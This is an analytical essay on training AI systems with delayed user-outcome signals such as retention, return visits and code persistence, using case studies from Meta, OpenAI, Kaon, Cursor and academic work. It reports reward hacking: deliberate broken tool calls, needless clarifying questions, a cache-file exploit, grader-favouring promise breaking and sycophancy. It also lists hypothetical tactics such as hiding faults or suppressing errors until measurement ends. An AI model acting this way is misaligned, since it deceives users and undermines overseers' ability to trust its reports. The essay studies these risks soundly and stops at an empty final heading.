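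The paper's summary reports the 30% gain in retention alongside conversations that were "up to 70%" longer, but the two figures come from different tests. The filter that produced the 30% gain lengthened conversations by only about 17%. The paper also appears unfinished, with at least one result left as "X%". All its retention figures are relative. In a made-up example where 10 of every 100 users of the plain chatbot were still active on day 30, the best filter would have raised that to 13. The gains grew throughout the month, which Irvine and colleagues take to mean that people were leaving at a slower rate.

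The team reports no harmful side effects, but it measured little that could have revealed any. Users rated some replies from one to four stars, and 84% of the ratings were four stars. A filter trained to find four-star replies had no clear effect on conversation length, while filters trained to avoid the lowest ratings lengthened conversations by 9% to 10%. The team did not ask users whether they were glad to have spent a month with the app. It planned to retrain the chatbot and the filter in turn on the latest conversations, which would have trained the chatbot itself to produce the kind of replies the filter selected.

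### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Han and colleagues at Meta used users' reactions to train the model itself. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can leave a heart on a reply, which they do for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained one model on a million examples to predict these hearts, then used its predictions, along with separate scores for helpfulness and safety, to train a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and set the weight on hearts to 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

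In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the middle setting increased hearts by 9.7% and the highest by 28%. The helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, respectively. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

At the highest setting, the chatbot also learned to say goodbye more often. People tend to leave a heart as they close a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, including lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user typed gibberish, the chatbot repeatedly said goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

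Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were linked to retention, but training on them led the chatbot to end conversations, sometimes before they had properly begun. They suspect that this pleases people briefly at the expense of longer-term engagement. They report how the training affected hearts, but not how it affected retention.

Any effect on retention was probably tiny. A 28% increase in hearts means 128 per 100,000 messages instead of 100, a rise of 0.028 percentage points. The 8% higher odds of retention went with a rise of ten percentage points in a user's heart ratio. If that ratio counts hearts per message, and if hearts cause people to stay, the 28% increase would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%.

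Han and colleagues' predictions closely tracked the actual rate of hearts (correlation 0.95) across ten earlier chatbots that Meta had not trained on hearts. They caution that retention can be much harder to model, because it is so distant and may have little to do with any particular reply, but they still list it among the signals they would like to explore.

They also found that the heart predictor gave low scores to justified refusals and was poor at telling true answers from false ones. A separate safety reward had to offset the low scores for refusals. To stop the goodbyes, they suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, instead of adding the two scores.

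### How OpenAI chose a flattering GPT-4o

In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, recalls that this was controversial because some colleagues saw no reason to care whether people used it. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. This history comes from *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

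That month, OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. They kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried those on a sample of users. According to four employees, users of the winning candidate, which the company called HH, preferred its answers and came back more often. One team objected to HH's tone because they thought it was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. OpenAI released it on 25 April. Users soon complained about the flattery. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the idea had potential. The company began a full rollback three days after the release.

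In its post-mortem, OpenAI agrees that favourable user tests outweighed the doubts of expert testers. It says such tests measure "usage patterns", among other things, but doesn't mention return visits. It attributes the flattery to training changes, including a new reward based on users' ratings, that together weakened the main signal keeping flattery in check. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good.

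Return visits therefore helped OpenAI choose a flattering version of GPT-4o, called HH, but as far as anyone outside the company knows, training on them didn't cause the flattery. OpenAI might have released HH even without the data on return visits, because users also preferred its answers.

The case counts against the idea that a later signal will correct an earlier one. In its first statement on the affair, OpenAI blamed relying too much on short-term feedback. But the rate at which users returned the next day, a later signal than a thumbs-up, favoured the same version.

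The rollback restored GG, a version from March that was also flattering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, but OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't establish how much the April choice contributed, because some began before it and GG was the default model for much longer than HH.

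An average return rate can miss harm to a small number of users. After releasing the less flattering GPT-5 in August, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be seven people in a test group of 10,000. If all seven came back every day because of a delusion that the chatbot encouraged, they would slightly improve the group's return rate.

OpenAI had some earlier evidence that heavy use could be a warning sign. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it had surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often, but either explanation makes frequent use a doubtful measure of benefit.

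*Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima, cites people involved in training GPT-4o who said OpenAI had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their choices to train updates to the model. They also said the company credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. Choosing between two answers gives immediate feedback, so again the model could increase return visits even if the reward didn't include them.

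When OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o with GPT-5, the backlash was so strong that it quickly restored the old model for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it each day. That figure understates demand, because people had to pay at least $20 a month and select the model from a submenu for each new chat. More than 20,000 people signed petitions over the decision. Some of them credited the model with saving their lives, while doctors had linked it to psychotic delusions in some users. A retention metric would count both groups as successes if they kept using the model.

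### Kaon's reward for coming back

Kaon's main product is Emochi, an app in which people move through stories with AI characters. GamesBeat's *Kaon AI raises $60M for GenAI entertainment* reports that more than two million people use it each day, for an average of 150 minutes each. Kaon's *From Single-Turn RLHF to Temporal Preference Learning*, which describes the company's training method, refers to a live system with "tens of millions" of daily users. The company doesn't explain the difference between the two figures.

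Kaon had noticed that models which won comparisons of single replies often did no better than others at keeping users, and sometimes did worse. To shift its focus from the next reply to whether users returned for another session, it began to reward models for the time people spent reading, for continued chats and for return visits.

Kaon's formula discounts later rewards by how much real time has passed, and treats gaps within a session differently from gaps between sessions. This extends the horizon both by waiting for a later event and by linking one session to the next. Kaon doesn't publish the discount or the length of the measurement window. A sample training record in the Chinese version of the post has a field for whether the user returned the next day.

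The method also rewards what Kaon calls promise fulfilment. A character might introduce a "hook" on the fifth turn of a conversation, and the reward model checks whether the story has resolved it by the fifteenth. Novelists do the same, and readers generally like it. But if a session ends with the hook unresolved, the user has a reason to open the app tomorrow, so a reward for return visits also favours leaving hooks unresolved. In the cover-letter example, reply B's offer to settle the closing paragraph the next day is a hook of this kind.

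Kaon reports these results from what it calls a representative experiment:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Messages sent | +22.7% (±1.6) |
| Time spent chatting | +22.5% (±1.4) |
| New users active after one day | +5.9% (±2.3) |
| New users active after three days | +9.2% (±3.3) |
| New users active after seven days | +14.6% (±3.9) |

These gains are much larger than the fractions of a percent that recommender companies report, perhaps because new users of a companion app are easier to win or lose than established users of a video feed. Kaon doesn't give the number of users, the length of the test or details of the model it used for comparison. It also changed several parts of the reward at once, so readers can't tell how much the return visits contributed.

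In a narrower test, Kaon compared different points in the same conversation and treated slow reading followed by continued interest as a sign of quality. Training on these comparisons raised D7 retention by 2.3%. Comparing points within one conversation removes the effect of differences between users, but a return visit can't show which point was better, because both came before it. Kaon explains that when a conversation collapses, it concentrates the blame on turns where a character broke a promise or acted out of character. It gives no similar rule for dividing credit when a user comes back.

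Kaon knows that a model can game rewards based on time, for instance by padding its replies. It multiplies the time reward by

gate = σ(q − q₀) × penalty

where q is a separate quality score, q₀ is the minimum standard, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the penalty reduces the reward for repetitive or formulaic replies. Kaon describes time as counting only once a reply meets the standard, but the formula is more lenient. Before the penalty, a reply exactly at the standard keeps half its time reward, and one that falls a full point short still keeps about 27%.

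The company also watches for complaints, padding and a surge in requests for new replies, and it withdraws a model immediately if people spend longer in the app but return less often. This should catch a chatbot that wastes people's time, but it wouldn't catch one that creates a compulsion, because both would rise. In PYMNTS's *Kaon Uses AI to Build a Different Video Story for Every Viewer*, Kaon's chief executive, Jay Dang, presents habit as a point in the product's favour, saying that people's use is "actually habit-driven", not just a response to novelty.

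Kaon Labs, the company's research arm, wants models to learn from each person during a conversation, treating corrections, changes of subject and silence as signals. It complains that standard benchmarks can't measure whether a model's last sentence "actually caught you". A chatbot that learned this way could find out which hooks work on each user. Williams and colleagues found similar targeting in their simulations.

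### What the companies promise

Concern about this kind of training is older than ChatGPT. In 2020, some OpenAI employees worried about Replika, a companion app that used the company's language model and whose users often fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who then did policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm had been foreseen.

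OpenAI now says it does not pursue some forms of engagement. In August 2025, it wrote that it cared more about whether people had done what they came for than about clicks or time spent, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* made the point about time spent a formal principle: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

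Neither document makes the same promise about return visits, and the August statement treats them as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. This matters because retention can rise without conversations getting much longer. In Chai's experiment, the filter that barely lengthened conversations raised retention twice as much as the filter that lengthened them most. A chatbot that finished every conversation quickly but gave the user a reason to come back the next day could satisfy OpenAI's principle and still be very effective at creating a daily habit.

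OpenAI has also continued to set goals for ChatGPT usage. In October 2025, Turley told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. According to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman wanted to make "better use of user signals". This could mean thumbs-up ratings, return visits or other signals, and OpenAI could use them to train models or to choose which one to release.

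Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that the default model OpenAI introduced in May 2026 asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions when people want casual advice. We would expect this from a company trying not to prolong conversations, but it is weak evidence about what the model was rewarded for, since Meta's chatbot also asked fewer questions after its training on hearts. The same update lets the model draw more on past chats, uploaded files and email, which saves users from repeating themselves but may also make them more reluctant to switch to another chatbot.

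Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, discourages flattery and any engagement or reliance that isn't in the user's real interest. Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* credits the company with recognizing that flattery can change the people who receive it. The constitution's rule goes further than OpenAI's promise about time, because it would also cover a chatbot that used guilt or suspense to bring people back. But the rule applies to what the model does in a conversation, so if two candidate models both seem to follow it and one brings back more users, the company still has to decide whether to count that in the model's favour.

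## What changes when the delayed signal is whether the work held up?

The company behind the cover-letter chatbot could ignore return visits and check whether the letter led to an interview. It would then count a user who got an interview as a success, even if they never opened the app again, and a daily user who got none as a failure. Reply B, the draft with an offer to finish it tomorrow, would score higher than the finished letter only if the extra day produced letters that employers preferred.

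Other outcomes of this kind are code that stays in a project, a purchase that suits the buyer and a lesson a student still remembers a month later. They look safer than the return visits Kaon rewards, because they measure the work rather than the user's attachment to the product. They can also reflect facts the user couldn't have known during the conversation, such as whether the advice was good.

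These signals still reward effects after the interaction. The update for a single reply is the same as before, with whether the user gets an interview as the outcome Y, but the measurement window may have to be longer than a week because employers are slow to answer. Training would favour anything in the reply that brought interviews within the window, including encouragement to exaggerate qualifications or to apply only for undemanding jobs. A tutoring system rewarded for results on a test a month later could drill the likely questions and neglect the rest of the subject.

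### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor's own model, Composer, edits a user's files and runs commands. Developers mostly train coding models on simulated tasks, but Jackson and colleagues argue that users are much harder to simulate than their computers. In 2026 they described real-time RL, which trains models with real users instead. Cursor first used it on Tab, an earlier coding model.

Each cycle takes about five hours. Cursor releases a version of Composer, collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from its sessions with users, and converts the users' responses into rewards. It then updates the model's weights, tests the new version to check that nothing has become much worse, and releases it.

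In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the model's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor doesn't give the starting rates or the number of users. Part of the reward came from the model's edits, but Cursor doesn't say whether an edit's persistence counted towards the reward or was only measured in the test.

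The short cycle limits how long Cursor can wait for an outcome. Jackson and colleagues want each update to use data from the version they are updating, because older data makes training harder and increases the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. If they waited seven days to see whether an edit survived, more than 30 newer versions could have replaced the one that wrote it. Kuaishou had a similar problem with return visits.

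Cursor also uses the persistence of code to choose its harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes a "Keep Rate", the fraction of an agent's code changes that remain in the codebase after fixed intervals. Cursor A/B tests harnesses by comparing their Keep Rates and having a language model judge from users' replies whether they were satisfied. A user who moves on to the next feature probably got what they wanted, while one who pastes in an error trace did not. Through these tests, persistence shapes the product even if the model's training reward omits it.

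### Avoiding a bad score

Composer calls tools to read files and run commands, and sometimes a call is invalid. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing.

Some invented numbers show why a model would learn to make broken calls. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and an example with a broken call is discarded, which counts as 0. On a task that the model completes 30% of the time, an honest attempt averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which is worse than 0. No update rewards the broken call directly, but penalizing failed attempts makes them less likely, and some of that probability shifts to broken calls. On a task that the model completes 70% of the time, an honest attempt averages 0.4, so a broken call is the better option only on hard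 tasks. Cursor fixed the problem by treating broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call earns −1, an honest attempt is better even on the 30% task, where it averages −0.4.

The second hack was harder to spot. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that asking more questions never became a disadvantage. Without intervention, the model would have made far fewer edits. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward, but it doesn't explain what it changed.

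In both cases the model avoided producing anything that could earn a bad score. Neither hack depended on influencing events after the interaction, so they are evidence of reward hacking with real users but not of a longer horizon. A persistence rate can be gamed in the same way, because it covers only the edits an agent makes, and the agent can raise it by skipping the difficult ones. Return visits don't have this particular gap, since every user either comes back or doesn't.

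Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because people who need working code will notice, and each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". Their argument is plausible for faults that users can see. But the company caught the clarifying questions because it was tracking how often the model edited code. A hack that left all the tracked figures looking normal would produce no such report.

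### Longer tasks under a new name

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours before returning to the user. Feedback will then be less frequent but clearer, because the user will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. Cursor is adapting real-time RL to learn from this feedback. This change mainly makes the interaction longer, since measurement still ends when the user inspects and rates the work.

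Cursor's later publications also focus on long tasks. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in simulated sessions, with rewards for correct and concise code. When a task becomes too long for the model to handle at once, the model writes a summary and continues from it. The final reward applies to everything the model wrote, including the summaries, so the model learns to write summaries that help it later in the same task. The report leaves "longer term training signal" to future work.

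Long tasks make it hard to tell which decision deserves the credit. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* notes that one attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a single reward at the end is a noisy signal of what went wrong. Cursor inserted a short hint where the model had made a mistake, then trained the model to respond the same way without the hint. It also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In some of these, the model had to rebuild a feature that Cursor had removed from a codebase. Composer 2.5 once used a leftover cache file to work out a deleted function's signature, a reward hack that simulated training made possible.

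Cursor then trained its models jointly with SpaceXAI. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the training data included trillions of tokens of Cursor data covering how developers work with agents. *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes training on a wide range of agent tasks, and *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a longer reinforcement learning run weighted towards problems that take many hours. None of Cursor's three announcements mentions rewards based on what users do later, though Cursor may still be using them.

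Cursor became Grok Build at the end of November 2026. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that it kept its agent harness, so the new product retains choices that Cursor made partly based on Keep Rate.

### Feedback after the purchase

The strongest evidence that later feedback can make a model more honest comes from a simulated shop. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a customer who rates a chatbot at the end of a conversation is partly rating a prediction of how the purchase will turn out. The chatbot can make that prediction more favorable by helping the customer choose well or by claiming that a television has a feature it lacks. Both can earn the same rating before the television arrives.

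Let s be the facts that matter, such as the television's features, and z the customer's state of mind after the conversation. U(s, z) is how well things turn out, given those facts and what this customer goes on to do. The two kinds of feedback average U over different beliefs about s:

Foresight value = E[ U(s, z) ], with s drawn from the customer's beliefs, b(s | z)

Hindsight value = E[ U(s, z) ], with s drawn from a world model, P(s)

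The chatbot's words affect z and therefore the customer's beliefs. Liang and colleagues propose keeping the conversation out of the world model's prompt, so that a false claim can't make the simulated television better. The claim can still influence what the customer buys, and the customer rates the chatbot after seeing the simulated result.

The researchers trained two small Llama models as shop assistants. Each customer needed one feature, such as 8K resolution, and had three products to choose from. The assistant could see the products' details, but the customer had to ask. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to the assistants of two shops, decided what to buy and chose the service it preferred. In the hindsight version, it learned whether its purchase had the required feature before choosing the service.

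They scored the real benefit to the customer as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. They also recruited 200 people to shop with pre-generated replies from the trained assistants. The simulated results below are for Llama-2-7B and the human results for Llama-3-8B.

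| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers: satisfaction (−1 to 1) | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Simulated customers: real benefit | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| People: rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People: rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| People: real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| People: rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

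People rated the two assistants almost equally before they knew the result. A company comparing them on end-of-conversation ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

The effect extended beyond shopping. On the hallucination tests in TrustLLM, a benchmark of trustworthiness, Llama-3-8B scored 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on hindsight. On a separate test of spotting false answers to questions, training on immediate feedback lowered its score from 0.57 to 0.50, while training on hindsight barely changed it, at 0.58. Sycophancy improved only slightly, from 0.685 to 0.667 (lower is better).

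### Simulating the outcome or waiting for it

A model supplied the result during training, and people in the human study finished the whole exercise in a median of just under five minutes, so nobody in these experiments waited for a real outcome. The result was also easy to check, such as whether a television had 8K resolution. The study is good evidence for collecting feedback once the relevant facts are known, but weaker evidence that a company would get the same benefit by surveying customers a month later.

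Liang and colleagues used simulation because exposing real people to the consequences of bad advice is impractical and ethically difficult. As a result, nothing real is measured after the conversation ends. Their method is closest to finishing a task in a simulator, one of the ways to produce approval that Farquhar and colleagues list, with a simulated customer taking the later actions.

The simulator didn't have to be very good. When Llama-2-7B acted as its own world model instead of using a model ten times its size, the real benefit fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback. But a shop is an easy test. The researchers acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture longer chains of cause and effect, which would matter for advice about a career or a medical treatment.

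They also argue that the assistant has no incentive to distort the world model's errors, because those errors don't depend on what it tells the customer. But it could still benefit from them. If the world model wrongly treated one brand as reliable, an assistant that steered everyone to that brand would get good ratings, and only real purchases would expose the mistake.

Models may also behave differently in simulations. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says the model can sometimes tell when its environment is fake, and then tries tricks to get more reward. This is a reason to check simulated training against outcomes from real use.

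Waiting for real outcomes would make the feedback noisier and sparser. Liang and colleagues prove a result that helps with deciding how long to wait. If feedback covers N steps after the interaction, the estimated difference in benefit between two policies can be wrong by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With γ = 0.9 and a range of 1, the bound is 9 at N = 0, about 3.1 at N = 10 and less than 0.05 at N = 50. It limits the error from consequences that come too late to count, but not from those that the customer never discovers.

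In one of the study's failures, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, which two of the products had, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained on hindsight mentioned only the $950 one and called it the only suitable option. The customer bought it and would have found that it had the right racks, so the feedback would have been favourable even though the customer spent $180 more than necessary. Waiting longer wouldn't have revealed the cheaper machine, but a simulation can show the customer such alternatives, and the researchers' "oracle" version gave the customer full information about the options.

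Most of Cursor's feedback arrives within an hour, and most of Liang and colleagues' arrives within minutes. Neither case shows what a tutoring, health or customer-support system would learn from results that took weeks to arrive.

### How work could appear to hold up

The dishwasher would have counted as a good purchase because the customer didn't know about the alternative. A coding agent could also earn a good score for lasting work without doing better work. Some of the behaviours below have appeared in experiments or products, though not always in response to a delayed reward.

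| Behaviour | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Leave out work that might fail | Observed at Cursor |
| Conceal a better option | Observed by Liang and colleagues |
| Write tests that are too easy to fail | Observed by Farquhar and colleagues, who rewarded the model for passing its own tests |
| Praise the work so that the user doesn't check it | Anthropic observed the praise, but not this effect on users |
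| Suppress error messages until the measurement window has closed | Possibility |
| Put faults where the user is unlikely to look | Possibility |
| Make other code depend on the edit, so that removing it is difficult | Possibility |

Anthropic found that agents asked to evaluate their own work tend to praise it confidently, even when a person would call it mediocre. The problem is worst in subjective tasks such as design, where no test can determine whether the work is good.

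Acceptance by a human reviewer does not prove quality either. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) cites an analysis of 567 sets of changes written with Claude Code, of which project maintainers accepted 83.8%. It leaves open whether such high acceptance leads to lasting quality or whether problems build up over months of use.

Code that stays in use is evidence of good work only if someone would have removed it had it been bad, and fewer people now check. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, the share of developers using Cursor who let agents' code through without checking it themselves rose from 10% to around 40% in a month. *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) describes verification as the emerging bottleneck in software development.

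Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of one agent's edits are sound, compared with 70% of another's. If all developers check their code and remove every faulty edit, the persistence rates are 80% and 70%. If 40% of developers instead keep every edit without checking, the rates become 88% and 82%. Now suppose the second agent's faults are harder to see, and developers who do check miss half of them. Its rate rises to 91%, and a company that rewarded persistence would favour the agent that makes more mistakes. A longer window would correct this only if the hidden faults caused trouble before the window closed and developers traced that trouble back to the edits.

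## Does training on post-interaction outcomes produce goals that reach beyond the interaction?

A coding agent that suppressed error messages until the measurement window closed might only have learned to silence errors, because code that raises fewer of them tends to stay in the project. Its behavior would still look like planning around the date the window closed.

Three claims about a system trained on post-interaction outcomes are easy to confuse. The first is that training creates an incentive by giving higher scores to actions with certain later effects. The second is that the trained policy's actions produce those effects. The third is that the policy has a goal, meaning that it represents a later effect, such as the user's return, and chooses actions because it predicts they will cause that effect.

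Designers can usually identify the incentive from the reward, and an A/B test like Kaon's can check the behaviour, but neither shows whether the system has a goal.

### A closing question

Suppose a chatbot trained to get users to return within seven days now ends most of its replies with an open question, such as what the user wants to tackle next. It may simply have learned a habit of closing with questions, or it may ask because it predicts that asking will make this particular user more likely to return. If questions work about equally well on everyone in training, both versions behave alike and earn the same rewards, so training doesn't favor one over the other.

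A chatbot with a habit of asking users what they would like to do next time behaves differently from one with the goal of bringing them back when circumstances change. If a user mentions that their employer is closing their account tonight, the chatbot with the habit still asks about next time, while the one with the goal drops the question or suggests opening a personal account. If the company adds a tool for sending reminders, only the chatbot with the goal has a reason to schedule reminders that nobody asked for.

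A goal can also concern only the reply itself. Carlsmith gives the example of a model whose only goal is for its answer to be honest, whatever the answer leads to. A chatbot could similarly have the goal of ending its replies on a question, whatever happens afterward.

Agents often pursue unintended goals outside the conditions they trained in, so their behaviour in training is a weak guide to their goals. To study this, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on over 100 sequences of tasks, then tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

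### Can a model work out what earns reward?

One argument for expecting goals that reach beyond the interaction is that a capable model might infer what its own training rewards and pursue that directly. Its training data includes a good deal of text about how developers train chatbots, which could support that inference.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, provide the best evidence that something like this happens. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and lets its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. When the grader and the user want the same thing, a reward-seeker looks just like a model that is trying to help. So the researchers changed what models believed. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such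 as style guides and meeting transcripts, in which the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer the opposite. A second copy got the reverse. In its simplest form, their measure for a style f is

gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f and users don't) − (rate of f when users want f and the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means the model favors the grader. Describing only one party's taste didn't work, because models inferred that the other parties shared it.

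The researchers applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during the run, while gaps between other parties changed comparatively little. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding finished tasks, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

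The method also produced sensible results on models whose leanings the researchers knew. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, reports a gap on one coding style of 86 percentage points for a model that had learned to cheat on tests and 33 for the same model without that training. A model with a weaker tendency to cheat shifted far less.

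The growth during training may not occur in all models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so this null result doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it makes it risky to extend the o3 result to other chatbots trained with reinforcement learning.

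Højmark and colleagues varied what models believed the grader wanted but not how long after the task the score arrived, so a model could side with the grader in all these tests without caring about anything that happens after the task. But a reward-seeking chatbot that believes its score depends on whether the user comes back by next Monday has a reason to care about what happens until then. A late reward could therefore give a model a long horizon even if training had only instilled a readiness to please the grader.

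That step requires the chatbot to know about the return visits. Højmark and colleagues chose coding partly because it often contains clear clues about grading, such as unit tests. A conversation about a cover letter contains no clue that anyone will count visits afterwards. The chatbot would have to learn this elsewhere, perhaps from a public description of its training like the one Kaon published. This is plausible, since the invented documents served much the same purpose in the experiment, but nobody in these studies tested it with return visits.

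There is some evidence of models considering effects beyond the current episode without being prompted to. While reading transcripts of standard evaluations, Højmark and Newman (2026, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*) noticed that GLM-5.3 occasionally considered how its actions might shape later models. In some cases it reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced and so become more likely. The environments didn't mention training. However, the later effects it considered were on AI systems, not on whether a user would return, and it seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers shared.

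### Does variety favour a goal over a habit?

One goal can replace many habits, which should matter more as training covers more kinds of situations. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 forum post, presents a toy model of this. In the model, each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or relies on a skill specific to that environment. Both can improve with practice, and practice in one environment partly carries over to others.

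Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company trains a model on a fixed number of conversations, spread evenly over 20 kinds. A habit that suits only one kind gets a twentieth of the training it would get if every conversation were of that kind. If reasoning about reward carries over from each kind to every other at 30% strength, it gets (1 + 19 × 0.3)/20, or about a third, of the training it would get if every conversation were of the same kind.

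In the post's simulations, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still win if there were enough different environments, it gave some advantage on average, and it carried over at least as well as direct skills. The author calls several of the assumptions unrealistic, including that getting better at a task one way doesn't help with doing it the other way.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on language models. The paper predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. This prediction concerns how widely a strategy applies, not the length of its time horizon, so a model that seeks an immediate score in every environment would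 fit it.

The argument also has a gap, because the habit of closing with a question works in conversations about cover letters, recipes and heartbreak, and so generalizes as well as any goal could. A commenter on the toy model made a similar point about arithmetic, which generalizes widely but has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training favors a goal of bringing users back only if different users need different treatment. If job seekers return for interview practice and students return because the last explanation was clear, a policy that predicts what will bring each person back has an advantage over one that always asks a question.

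Even then, a collection of habits could produce the behavior without a goal that reaches beyond the interaction. The model that Williams and colleagues trained could have singled out gullible users with a few learned associations between cues and replies.

### How much is left for a goal to earn?

Return visits are a noisy signal. If a closing question raises the return rate from 40% to 42%, a researcher would need about 9,500 conversations with the question and 9,500 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. A tactic that helps only one user in fifty would require about fifty times as many conversations, since most would be irrelevant to it.

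A large app has enough users to learn from delayed outcomes even when they are noisy. The noise mostly slows learning, and it favours behaviour that training can reinforce with evidence from many conversations. This gives a simple habit a head start, but it also helps a general goal more than many separate tactics, so I don't think noise alone shows that training won't produce goals.

The objection is stronger if a habit already earns most of the available reward. Suppose the closing question raises the return rate to 42%, and ideal treatment of each user would raise it to 43%. All the extra prediction needed for ideal treatment would then add only one percentage point, and a KL penalty could easily cancel out that gain.

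*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives some support to this view. In its experiments, reinforcement learning caused small, gradual changes inside language models, concentrated in formatting features. Directly adjusting those features recovered around 80% of the improvement from training. Ending a response with a question is close to a formatting choice. However, the paper also concludes that reinforcement learning mainly draws out what a model already contains, and a model trained on millions of sales emails already contains some concept of wanting a customer back.

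Meta's chatbot trained on heart reactions is a good example of a habit. It said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish, which is much easier to explain if goodbyes had simply become more likely than if the chatbot was planning to win that user's affection. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* takes a similar view of recent models in general, speculating that they try to appear successful but that much of this comes from "a kludge of motivations that perform well in training" rather than one coherent goal.

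### When does planning pay?

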